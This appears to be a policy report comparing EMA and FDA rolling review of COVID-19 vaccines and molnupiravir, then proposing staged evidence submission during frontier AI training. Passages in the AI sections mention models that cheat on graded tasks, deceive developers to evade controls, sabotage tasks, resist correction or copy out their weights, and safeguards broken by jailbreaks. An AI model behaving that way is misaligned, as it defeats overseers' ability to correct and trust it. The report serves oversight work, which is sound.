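On 10 December the agency took the evidence to its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public. The FDA had committed in October to holding such a meeting before authorising any COVID-19 vaccine, and to publishing the briefing papers at least two full business days beforehand. The committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Mezher reported that most of those who did not vote in favour later said they objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds and would have supported the vaccine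 for adults. They could not vote for adults alone because the agency asked the committee a single question. The evidence for 16- and 17-year-olds was limited, as they made up only 153 of the 40,277 people in one of the main efficacy analyses.

The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, 11 December. Marks had predicted that the decision would take "days to a week" after the meeting. News reports claimed that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it before Saturday or potentially lose his job. Hahn disputed that account. President Trump had publicly demanded that the agency hurry, and Britain, Canada and two other countries had already authorised the vaccine. The pressure may have shortened the last step by a few days, but it could have changed little else because the agency's reviewers had already judged the data favourably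 against the October standard.

### The licence application

Emergency authorization was temporary, and the FDA expected companies to keep collecting data and apply for a full licence as soon as they could. Pfizer and BioNTech used rolling submission for their application.

American law allows this for products with Fast Track status, which the FDA grants to treatments and vaccines for serious conditions if early data suggest they could address an unmet medical need. Pfizer asked for that status in May 2020 and received it in July. The status lets a company send completed sections of its application before the rest are ready. The agency may start reading them but does not have to, so a company can submit early and gain nothing if the reviewers are busy. The official review clock starts only when the last section arrives.

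Submitting this application in parts could have saved little time, because the two parts arrived 12 days apart. According to the FDA's *July Monthly Meeting Summary* (2021), minutes of the team reviewing the application, the first part arrived on 6 May 2021 and contained the summaries, the laboratory and animal studies, and the clinical data. The second and last part, on manufacturing, arrived on 18 May. The EMA, by contrast, had received manufacturing data before the main trial results.

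The FDA approved the vaccine on 23 August 2021, 97 days after the review clock started. The normal target for a priority review, six months after a 60-day filing period, fell on 16 January 2022. The saving of nearly five months is far more likely to have come from familiarity with the product and a decision to hurry. The twelve days between the two parts of the application are too few to explain it. The reviewers had assessed the vaccine once before, and since January they had been telling Pfizer what the application should contain. In July the team brought its target forward to 15 September, and the approval came earlier still, before the review's scheduled halfway meeting on 31 August.

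According to the July minutes, reviewers had sent Pfizer twelve sets of questions in eight weeks, and five sets were still unanswered. One open request was about the validity of the method for measuring whether the vaccine's RNA was intact. EMA had also asked about RNA integrity in late 2020. Inspectors had visited a factory in Belgium and were about to visit one in Massachusetts. The laboratory did not expect to finish its own tests of the product by the target date, because suppliers had run short of some materials. The team had no plan to consult the advisory committee this time.

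The clinical reviewers also had to decide how to handle studies of the vaccine's effectiveness that Pfizer had not included in its application. Millions of people had received the vaccine by then, and researchers were publishing these studies so quickly that the reviewers thought any summary would soon be out of date. As a compromise, the team considered stating in the final report whether the new studies contradicted the trials, without describing each one. A review that takes in evidence as it appears needs a rule like this so that the reviewers can finish their report.

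The FDA reviewed some data early before the pandemic and has continued to do so since. Under Real-Time Oncology Review, which started in 2018, developers of cancer drugs can send key trial results before the full application. In June 2025 the agency announced a priority voucher for selected medicines, with a target of one to two months from final submission to decision. A company with a voucher must send its manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the final submission. This resembles the one-month lead that the FDA had requested for COVID-19 vaccines. In both cases, the material sent early does not depend on the trial's results.

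### The two agencies compared

| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | Packages with agreed contents and dates | Submissions to the trial file when ready; for a licence, completed sections |
| Main readers | Two lead assessors from national agencies, then the full committee | Specialists on the agency's own staff |
| Questions to the company | A cumulative list, carried from one cycle to the next | Requests from individual specialists at any time |
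| Conclusion on each batch | A dated interim opinion | No formal opinion |
| Outside scrutiny before the decision | Comments from member states on the committee | A public meeting and vote by outside experts |
| Final decision | European Commission, after the committee's opinion | The FDA itself |

Very little of this early activity binds either agency. Neither the FDA's months of correspondence about a trial nor EMA's interim opinions commit the agency to a decision, and the FDA's advisory committee vote isn't binding. The company is more tightly bound, because the FDA can place a trial on hold and can refuse authorization if the evidence falls short. The FDA came closest to committing itself with the two-month rule, which it kept to because of publicity, since the guidance had no legal force.

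It is hard to tell which arrangement is faster. Ghadanian and Schafheutle found that the FDA took a median of 36 days from application to emergency authorisation for COVID-19 medicines, against 24 days for EMA's conditional authorisations. Yet the FDA was first to authorise every product that both agencies cleared, because companies had applied there first. Neither median includes the work before the application, so the figures don't measure the total effort.

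Continuous contact lets a developer get an answer from the right specialist without waiting for a review cycle to end, but it leaves a record that outsiders can hardly follow. EMA's published report at least dates each interim opinion. Much of the equivalent detail for the FDA, including Pfizer's log and the July minutes, became public only after a group of doctors and scientists sued the agency for its files. If a late finding had contradicted something FDA staff had accepted months earlier, outsiders would have had difficulty establishing what the staff had accepted and on what evidence.

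## What late findings did to vaccine reviews already under way

Late findings upset earlier conclusions about at least four COVID-19 products in Europe, three vaccines and one antiviral drug, with a different outcome each time.

| Product | What EMA had accepted | What arrived late | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Laboratory and animal data | Less intact mRNA in early commercial batches | Bridge the gap: authorisation after a process fix, with further data due later |
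| CureVac vaccine | Early data, as enough to open a review | Large trial showing 48% efficacy | Stop the application: the company withdrew |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | The whole file | Rare blood clots with low platelets | Restrict use after approval: new warnings, and age limits in many countries |
| Molnupiravir, an antiviral | Interim trial result, as enough to advise on early use | Weaker full result and later studies | Reverse earlier advice: EMA recommended refusal |

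### Pfizer-BioNTech: less intact mRNA in the commercial batches

EMA's committee finished reviewing the first package in early November 2020 and had no major objections to the laboratory and animal studies. A major objection is EMA's term for a problem that rules out approval unless the company resolves it. The second package, on manufacturing, raised problems because the companies had changed how they made the vaccine.

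The efficacy results came from volunteers who had received vaccine made by what the companies called Process 1. Process 2, meant for commercial supply, ran at a larger scale, used a different kind of DNA template to produce the mRNA, and purified the product differently. The mRNA carries the instructions for the virus's spike protein, and a broken strand may yield an incomplete protein or none. EMA's *Quality rolling review CHMP overview and list of questions* (2020) reported that 78.1–82.8% of the mRNA was intact in Process 1 batches, compared with 59.7% under Process 2.

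A leaked EMA email of 23 November reported a fall from about 78% to 55%, according to *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an investigation in the medical journal BMJ. These figures may describe a different stage of production from the list's, which are for the active substance. The assessors suspected that more mRNA broke when the company turned that substance into finished vaccine.

The companies had proposed to release any batch with at least 50% intact mRNA. The assessors called this limit too wide because the clinical batches had ranged from 69% to 81%. Some trial participants had recently received early Process 2 vaccine, but the interim analysis excluded them and the company didn't expect to include them in the final analysis. So there was no efficacy result for vaccine near the proposed limit. The assessors also wanted to know whether the mRNA fragments could make cells produce unintended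 proteins.

The committee adopted the list on 30 November, with three major objections. The factories lacked the necessary European certification, the company had not shown that the commercial vaccine was comparable to the trial vaccine, and it had supplied no data on full-scale batches from its Belgian plant. The BMJ counted two objections, perhaps because two of them have the same number in the list.

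EMA recommended authorisation three weeks later. By then the company had found a cause. It had assumed that two RNA building blocks, ATP and CTP, were present in excess, but they could run short during production. After it added more, 75% of the mRNA in the next batch was intact. The assessors asked for results from two more batches, and EMA eventually accepted that the adjustment consistently brought the share of intact mRNA closer to Process 1 levels.

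The company also supplied bridging evidence, which comes from a smaller study and shows that results from one version of a product hold for a changed version. Laboratory tests found that mRNA from the two processes had the same sequence and folded structure, and that cells given either kind made proteins of similar size. The overall pattern of mRNA fragments was also similar, though Process 2 batches contained somewhat more fragments. All of this evidence was chemical and biological, and no trial had compared the two versions in people.

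EMA questioned several release limits for the finished vaccine, including the one for intact mRNA, and had the company tighten them. It then used the conditional authorisation to set deadlines for what was missing. The company had to supply data on full-scale production by March 2021. By July it had to describe the mRNA fragments in detail, check whether any unintended protein resembled a human one closely enough to risk an autoimmune reaction, and revise the limits as more data came in. It had to report monthly on some of this work.

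The assessors gave several reasons for thinking the remaining risk was low. The dose was only 30 micrograms of mRNA. Trial participants had received vaccine containing such fragments without an unacceptable level of side effects. Any single kind of fragment would be far rarer than the intact molecule, and the immune system would respond mainly to the spike protein. Most of these arguments, though sensible, are inferences rather than measurements, and EMA wrote that the limited data "do not fully address the uncertainties" about unintended proteins.

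The follow-up took longer than the original deadlines suggest. The company met the obligation on full-scale production in May 2021. It sent the data on fragments and limits on 2 August, but EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021) shows that the agency still had questions in October. EMA's *Assessment report on the renewal of the marketing authorisation* (2022) lists the obligation to characterise the mRNA as fulfilled.

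The BMJ complained that it was "unclear how the agency's concerns were satisfied". It had asked regulators and manufacturers what percentage of intact mRNA they considered acceptable, and none would give a figure. EMA replied that the amount of truncated mRNA was too low to be a safety risk and that the manufacturer had resolved the issue by providing more information. The BMJ noted that this did not address efficacy. Health Canada was more specific, saying Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process. EMA also warned that the leaker had partly doctored the files, though it accepted that individual emails were authentic.

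The complaint is only half right, because EMA's public report, in a version dated three weeks before the BMJ article, describes the process fix, the comparison studies and the obligations. But the report omits the percentages and the final limit, so readers could learn how EMA dealt with the gap but not how large it was or how much remained. The list of questions, which contains figures, became public later through the Danish Parliament.

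### CureVac: a promising start and a weak trial result

EMA opened its review of CureVac's vaccine on 12 February 2021, after preliminary laboratory and early clinical studies suggested that the vaccine triggered antibodies and immune cells against the virus. It had opened the Pfizer-BioNTech review on the same kind of evidence.

In the first five cycles CureVac submitted laboratory data, initial manufacturing data, a risk management plan and preliminary results from early studies in adults. Meanwhile its large trial was running in ten countries in Europe and Latin America, with almost 40,000 participants. The company announced the final result on 30 June. The vaccine group had 83 cases of COVID-19 and the placebo group had 145, which the company calculated as an efficacy of 48%.

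That is just below the 50% the FDA had asked for in October 2020. The company blamed new variants, which had caused nearly all the cases its laboratories could sequence. EMA couldn't use the antibody findings, though correct, to predict how many infections the vaccine would prevent. By then Europe also had two mRNA vaccines whose trials had shown efficacy of more than 90%, so a third with half that efficacy was much less useful than it would have been a year earlier.

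EMA continued its review for more than three months after the result, until CureVac withdrew on 11 October, shortly after the sixth cycle began. By then EMA had made no recommendation for or against the vaccine, according to its *Questions and answers on end of rolling review for CureVac’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). The modest efficacy was still an unresolved problem, as were some questions about quality that affected the balance of benefits and risks.

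CureVac said it withdrew to concentrate on a different COVID-19 vaccine programme. It had also estimated that approval could not come before the second quarter of 2022. EMA noted that the company could request another rolling review or apply for authorisation later. The late result therefore ended the application indirectly, by making it not worth finishing.

### AstraZeneca: a harm too rare for the trials to show

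The AstraZeneca vaccine had already passed its full review when the late finding arrived. The trials EMA considered in January 2021 had about 24,000 participants, and roughly half received the vaccine. In March, doctors in several countries reported an unusual combination of blood clots and a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, in recently vaccinated people. Some of the clots were in the veins that drain the brain, and some patients died.

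Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. EMA's safety committee concluded on 18 March that the benefits still outweighed the risks, but it could not rule out a link to the clots. On 7 April it said the product information should list them as a very rare side effect. A possible explanation was an immune reaction like one that the blood thinner heparin sometimes causes.

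The estimated risk rose as doctors learned what to look for. On 18 March the committee knew of 25 cases of the most worrying kinds among about 20 million vaccinated people in Britain and the European Economic Area, or roughly 1 in 800,000. For its April conclusion it examined 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people, or 1 in 290,000. Later that month EMA estimated the risk at about 1 in 100,000. The counts cover slightly different conditions, so the size of the increase is inexact, but the first figure was clearly much too low.

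Reviewers were unlikely to find this risk in the trial data, whether they read the data early or late. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of cases among 12,000 vaccinated volunteers is 0.12, so the chance of seeing at least one was about one in nine. A trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated participants for a 95% chance of at least one case, and a single case would not have shown that the vaccine was the cause.

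EMA kept the authorisation in place and set no age limit. It added warnings and, in May, advised against a second dose for anyone who had suffered these clots after the first. National authorities went further. France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over on 19 March, and Germany generally limited it to people aged 60 and over on 30 March. In April Britain, by then outside EMA's system, advised offering people under 30 an alternative, and in May it extended that advice to people under 40. Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme.

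COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, so they had more to gain from the vaccine, and the clots were reported more often in younger adults. A country with few infections and enough of another vaccine could reasonably restrict AstraZeneca's, while a country with many infections and too little of any other vaccine kept using it. EMA's director, Emer Cooke, explained in *Integrity of clinical data, additional clinical trials and studies, pharmacovigilance* (2021), a letter to members of the European Parliament, that countries weigh such local conditions themselves when they decide how to use an approved vaccine.

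Cooke's letter describes a similar late finding, that the mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, a usually mild inflammation of the heart muscle. A French study found about 1.3 extra cases per 10,000 males aged 12 to 29 in the week after a second dose of Moderna's vaccine, and 0.26 after Pfizer-BioNTech's. EMA recommended updating the product information for both. The agency had no reports of myocarditis from trials in children aged 5 to 11, but Cooke pointed out that such rare effects were unlikely to appear in those trials.

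### Molnupiravir: an effect that shrank

Molnupiravir, sold as Lagevrio, is a pill that causes errors in the coronavirus's genetic material as the virus multiplies. Its maker, Merck, tested it against a placebo in unvaccinated adults with mild or moderate COVID-19 and at least one risk factor for severe disease. At a planned interim analysis, 7.3% of those who took the drug had been hospitalised or died within 29 days, compared with 14.1% of those on placebo. Merck announced this on 1 October 2021 and stopped recruiting.

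EMA opened a rolling review later that month. European law also allows the agency to give national authorities an opinion on a medicine before authorisation, and Mezher (2021) reported in *EMA to offer recommendation on national use for Merck's molnupiravir* that this would take less time than a formal review. On 19 November EMA (2021) advised that countries could use molnupiravir for adults who did not need extra oxygen and were at increased risk of severe COVID-19, starting within five days of the first symptoms. EMA gave this advice because infections and deaths were rising across the EU, as Eglovitch (2021) explained in *EMA provides advice on using molnupiravir*. The agency later confirmed that the advice was based on the interim analysis.

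Merck released the full result a week after the advice. Now 6.8% of participants given the drug had been hospitalised or died, compared with 9.7% of those given placebo, a relative reduction of about 30%. The difference was 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.9, according to FDA (2023). The drug's effect was markedly smaller in the second half of the trial than in the first.

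Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones shows how far it fell:

| | Molnupiravir | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) |
| Participants added later | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) |
| Full trial | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) |

Among the participants added later, the drug group did slightly worse than the placebo group. Part of the reason may be chance. When a trial reports early because an interim result looks impressive, chance has probably inflated that result. The patients and the circulating variants also changed during the trial. The placebo group's event rate fell so far, from 14.1% to 4.7%, that the later participants were probably at lower risk to begin with.

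EMA's committee recommended refusing authorisation on 24 February 2023, fifteen months after the early advice. In *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Lagevrio (molnupiravir)* (2023), EMA explained that the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug reduced hospitalisation or death, or shortened the illness, in adults at risk. The committee also could not identify any group of patients who clearly benefited. Merck asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application on 21 June, before the re-examination had finished.

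Those fifteen months also brought results from PANORAMIC, a British trial with about 25,000 mostly vaccinated participants. About 1% were hospitalised or died, whether or not they took molnupiravir. Merck disputed EMA's conclusion, citing its own trial and studies of routine use. By early 2023 more than four million patients had taken the drug and more than 25 countries had authorised it, according to pharmaphorum's *Merck will appeal EU rejection of COVID drug Lagevrio*.

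Other regulators judged differently. Britain approved the drug in early November 2021, when only the interim results were public (Hospital Healthcare, 2021). The FDA waited for the full result and still authorised emergency use that December, but only for patients who could not have another treatment. Its advisers had voted 13 to 10 in favour, according to Patsnap Synapse's *European regulators recommend rejection of Merck’s Covid-19 drug molnupiravir*.

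### Why the outcomes differed

The outcomes depended mostly on what the late finding was about. Pfizer and BioNTech could fix a manufacturing fault and check the fix in a laboratory within weeks, while the evidence of benefit stayed strong. CureVac could not fix low efficacy, because it was a property of the vaccine itself. AstraZeneca's vaccine did cause harm, but mainly to people with less to gain from it, so countries could keep most of the benefit by changing who received it. EMA tried to do the same with the drug molnupiravir, but did not find a group in whom it clearly worked.

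Timing also mattered. EMA had not recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech or CureVac vaccine when their problems appeared, so it had no decision to undo. By the time problems appeared with AstraZeneca's vaccine and molnupiravir, people had already received them on the agency's advice.

### Does early reading create momentum towards approval?

Critics of rolling review worry that it makes refusal harder. Assessors who have spent months helping a company fix its file may grow reluctant to reject the product, and a publicly announced review raises expectations among politicians and patients. EMA's interim opinions don't bind it, but a formal rule can't control how these pressures would affect people's judgement.

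The Pfizer-BioNTech case partly supports the critics. EMA went from three major objections to a positive opinion in 21 days, and turned much of what it had asked for into post-approval obligations. It supported the authorisation's first annual renewal even though four of the five manufacturing obligations were still unfulfilled when its committee assessed the renewal in October 2021.

EMA's decision has a simpler explanation, though. By then, a large trial had shown the vaccine to be 95% effective, deaths from COVID-19 were still rising worldwide, and the company had found and corrected the main fault. A committee seeing the whole file for the first time in December might well have reached the same decision. Conditional authorisation, rather than early reading, let EMA postpone the remaining questions. Early reading probably did help the assessors in this case, because they raised the mRNA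 problem before the formal review began.

CureVac's withdrawal is limited evidence against momentum. The European Commission had agreed to buy 225 million doses, according to Agence Europe's *CureVac withdraws its first Covid-19 vaccine*, and EMA had worked on the file for eight months, yet EMA was still pressing the company on quality and efficacy. But the company withdrew before the committee had to decide, so nobody knows whether EMA would have refused.

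Molnupiravir is a better test because EMA had to decide. It had opened a rolling review, publicly advised on early use and seen other countries authorise the drug, all of which should have pushed it towards approval, but it recommended refusal. The fifteen-month delay leaves some doubt, since momentum could have slowed the decision without changing it. By then the emergency had also eased and other treatments were available, so refusal had fewer drawbacks.

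The fact that most vaccines in rolling review obtained authorisation says little either way, because EMA admitted only products that already looked promising.

A regulator may also become attached to a decision after making it. In November 2021 the BMJ reported irregularities at Ventavia, a contractor that had run three sites in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial. EMA looked into the report with the FDA and concluded that it did not affect the vaccine's benefits or risks. The small number of participants involved supports that conclusion, although it could look like an agency defending its own approval, particularly as EMA does not request or re-analyse raw data sets. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants, and the problems affected one of its three sites. Leaving out all 1,000 could hardly have changed the trial's result, which was eight cases in the vaccine group against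 162 in the placebo group.

Acting early did the clearest damage with molnupiravir, through EMA's public advice rather than the rolling review. Assessors could have read the interim data in private and waited a week for the full result. But once EMA had told countries how to use the drug, patients could receive it based on an effect that the rest of the trial did not support.

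## What AI developers could submit at each stage of training

BioNTech could send EMA its animal studies in October 2020 because the result of the large trial would not change them. An AI developer also produces some evidence during training that later training will not overturn, so a reviewer can assess it when it arrives. Much of the other evidence describes a model that will soon change.

No regulator, company or researcher appears to have published a schedule that sorts the two. The schedule below, constructed for this report, combines the vaccine agencies' practice with items from existing AI rules and proposals.

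| Stage | What the developer submits | What a reviewer could conclude | What must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training plan, data filtering, security of the weights, predicted capabilities, planned tests and pass marks | Whether filtering and security suit the predicted capabilities, and whether the tests could detect a dangerous one | Whether the predictions were right |
| During pre-training | Capability tests on checkpoints, comparison with the predictions, changes to the plan | Whether the model already has a dangerous capability, and whether it is ahead of the predictions | Any finding that the final model lacks a dangerous capability |
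| During post-training | Behaviour tests on checkpoints, records of problems in training and of the developer's response | What went wrong, and whether the developer found the cause | How the final model behaves |
| After safeguards are added | Description of the safeguards, results of attempts to break them | How much effort it takes to defeat each safeguard | Whether the safeguards work as well on the final model |
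| Final model | Fingerprint of the weights, repeats of the most important tests, answers to all open questions, the complete safety case | Whether the model is safe enough for its stated use | Harms that appear only in wide use |

Each batch would also carry forward the questions still open from earlier ones, as EMA's packages do.

### Before training

The pre-training batch has the most support in existing proposals. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what companies could disclose before a large run begins:

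- the expected start and end dates
- the expected computing power
- the training data, including any biological sequences and any steps against tampering
- the predicted capability level, and whether it comes near a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during the run
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing clusters
- physical, personnel and cyber security
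- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long

Reviewers can check several of these items against one another. Computing power, data and length of training together give a rough idea of how capable a model should be, so reviewers can question a company's prediction if it does not fit those figures. Early notice would also let government testers keep staff free for the end of the run, which Belfield thinks might speed up the evaluation.

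Belfield sees little reason to keep the evaluators' names confidential, because companies already publish such information after training. The public would learn whether the company considers its security sufficient, while governments would receive the details, including the company's security level on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. It is harder to decide whether to publish dates, computing power and data, because competitors could use them to infer release plans and costs. Belfield gives the arguments for and against publishing them but does not choose.

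Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all this information. That is convincing for dates and computing power. But a company that expects a regulator to check its capability forecast later will probably spend more time on it or make it vaguer.

Belfield's list would give a government notice of what is coming, but a reviewer also needs evidence to assess. For data filtering, the developer could submit samples of what it removed and what it kept, so that the reviewer could estimate how much dangerous material got through. For security, the reviewer needs to know how strong an attack the company should be able to withstand. The outside threats listed in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, include a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals,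 working for several months with up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. An inspector could test the company's defences against such a team before there were any weights to steal.

The batch should also set the pass marks. The FDA published its 50% efficacy threshold before Pfizer's first result, which made it hard to argue for a lower one afterwards. An AI developer could likewise state which score on each test would count as dangerous before anyone sees the results. The Code already requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

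### While the model is changing

If an external tester finds during pre-training that a checkpoint can already give substantial help with a cyberattack, the developer has a dangerous model on its servers, whatever later training does to it. If the tester doesn't find this ability, they can't firmly conclude that the finished model will lack it, because post-training may still add it or make it easier to bring out.

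The positive finding is useful because many companies have promised to act on one. METR counted twelve published safety policies in December 2025, and eight of them set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for any model that reaches its "Critical" level during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". These promises work only if someone tests the model often enough to notice when it reaches a threshold.

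Post-training produces a different kind of evidence, which includes test results and a record of the training itself. Testers can check whether a checkpoint deceives its users, sabotages a task or resists correction, but the next round of training may change the results. The training record stays useful for longer. For example, if a developer discovers that the model has learned to cheat on automatically graded tasks and then trains the cheating away, the reviewer would want to know how the developer noticed, what it changed and whether the cheating came back in another form.

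Someone who sees only the final model's good results cannot tell whether the developer removed a tendency to behave badly or only made it harder to detect. The European Commission text requires companies to describe the limits of their safeguards, such as the possibility that training on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify.

Developers could next submit evidence on safeguards, which the Code requires to be robust against deliberate attack, for instance through jailbreaks or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples). Evaluation teams should have access to both the protected model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing the two shows how much of the model's apparent safety comes from the safeguards and how much from a lack of ability. The best result a reviewer can report at this stage is a measure of effort, such as the number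 of hours skilled testers needed to get past a filter. A finding that nobody succeeded means little unless the reviewer also reports how many people tried and how long they had.

### Tying a batch to an exact model

A reviewer cannot use any of these results without knowing which version of the model produced them. A developer can partly solve this problem with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The string does not reveal the weights, so a developer can submit it to a regulator without handing over the model.

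The developer would compute a hash of each checkpoint it submits for testing and file the hash with the batch. Testers with access to the files would recompute the hash before testing. At the end, the reviewer would compare the final model's hash with those on file. The date a hash was filed would also give a fixed start for any waiting period before release.

The final model's hash will almost never match an earlier one, because training will have continued. A mismatch proves that something changed but not how much, since correcting one number alters the hash as completely as six more weeks of training. The developer therefore also needs to keep a record of changes, listing for each step the hash before and after, the data and method, the computing power used and the reason for the change. This record would connect every tested checkpoint to the model the company wants to release.

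A model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, tools and computing power per answer as well as its weights, so the developer should hash those settings and the filters too. Companies often compress the weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves nearly the same. Testers who reach the model only over the internet can't compute the hash and have to trust the developer, unless an inspector checks the files on the company's machines.

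Current EU rules contain parts of this system. The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the Code's transparency chapter, asks for evidence of a model's authenticity where it is available, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed". For a model offered as an online service, a web address is enough, but it is a weak identifier because the company can replace the model without changing the address. Companies must keep the documentation up to date and store it for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter adds a secure internal register of where unreleased weights are stored and a changelog for every update to the company's report on a model. A developer that already maintains both could add hashes with little extra work.

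### Rules and company policies that come close

The EU Code is the closest existing rule to a schedule of tests during training. Under its safety chapter, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development or the tools and users that have access to the model. The lighter tests do not have to meet the standards of rigour for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to a broader assessment.

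The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points. Companies choose them and justify their choices in a safety framework, which the Commission's AI Office receives unredacted. Companies must complete a full assessment before release, but they need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". Rolling review works on the same principle, but under the Code the company decides what is still appropriate.

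The main difference is when outsiders see the results. The Code does not require companies to send the AI Office results from trigger points as they arise. Companies include them in a report due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter version with its justification for release. The AI Office could therefore receive most of the evidence three weeks after the model's release. It might obtain results earlier by requesting records of a company's evaluations, but the Code does not make this routine. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

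California requires regular reporting on a narrower subject, catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their own models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

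The developer proposes the alternative schedule, and the law does not define "reasonable". The state receives a summary rather than the test results. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Unlike the EU Code, the law still gives a government office regular information about models that may not have been released.

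Two other provisions of SB 53 would help a rolling review. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could share checkpoints without publishing the report that the law requires at release. Developers must also report some serious problems within 15 days of discovering them, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights or a model copying out its own weights. Reports of serious problems during training could therefore reach the authorities before the next batch of evidence was due. Neither rule would cover lesser problems, which might reveal more about how the model was developing.

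Companies' own policies once contained the most precise testing intervals. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also accounts for better algorithms. OpenAI's draft that December called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. These intervals were not especially strict, since a developer following a fourfold rule could use three quarters of a run's computing power between one test and the next.

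OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the figures out when they rewrote their policies in 2025. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 addressed the timing or frequency of evaluations in some form. The policies from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

Anthropic's policy has also changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports cover all publicly released models, as well as models used only inside the company if Anthropic decides that these could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. A model still in training would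 be covered only if Anthropic was already using it and had made that judgement.

The newer policy is stronger on outside review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections on the reviewers' timing and access. But each report gives reviewers the company's account of its models at one moment, and a training run can begin and end in the few months between reports.

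METR's example safety framework, which companies can adapt to the EU Code, is closer to a staged schedule. METR (2025) says it sets specific trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations. It has separate parts on planning a model, testing during development and reassessing after material changes. METR warns that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance. The framework organises the developer's own work, so a rolling review would need to add an outside reader at each point.

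### Can a reviewer define the product?

For any of these arrangements to work, a reviewer must be able to identify what is under review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this is easy for frontier AI. They studied what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can block a product based on the results. They argue that drug regulation depends on a clearly identifiable unit, the molecule. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can combine their experiences to estimate a risk.

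Unlike a vaccine, an AI model is not a fixed product. Developers, customers and others can fine-tune it or build it into new software, and either can change its risks. This makes it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, or whether an incident with one version is relevant to another. Checkpoints from training also differ from one another, so a reviewer can't pool their results like those of patients in one trial.

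Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with drug molecules, and the contrast with COVID-19 vaccines is just as clear. Pfizer and BioNTech had chosen their vaccine's mRNA sequence before the large trial began. When they later changed the manufacturing process, laboratory tests could confirm that the sequence was the same. Post-training, by contrast, is meant to change what a model does, and no laboratory test can yet show that two sets of weights are equivalent in every way that matters for safety.

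The objection has limits. The two researchers say their analysis is not "an impossibility result", and they rank the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as bigger obstacles. The EU Code also partly solves the problem of definition by treating a "model" as a family of versions, including the most advanced versions, those same versions without safeguards, and the versions in wide use. It calls for assessing the risk of the family as a whole.

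The Code also lets companies apply conclusions about one model to another. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it expects no materially different route to harm, the model scores no higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Vaccine makers supply similar bridging evidence, but this provision would rarely help in a rolling review. The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, which a checkpoint has not. Training also usually raises capability scores, so the final model would tend to fail the comparison.

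The objection applies least to the batch submitted before training, because most of that batch concerns the company and its data. If an inspector finds the security of the weights adequate, the finding applies to every checkpoint stored under the same controls, until the model becomes valuable or dangerous enough to attract stronger attackers. A finding about data filtering also remains valid unless the developer later adds unfiltered data or gives the model a search tool that can retrieve what the filter removed.

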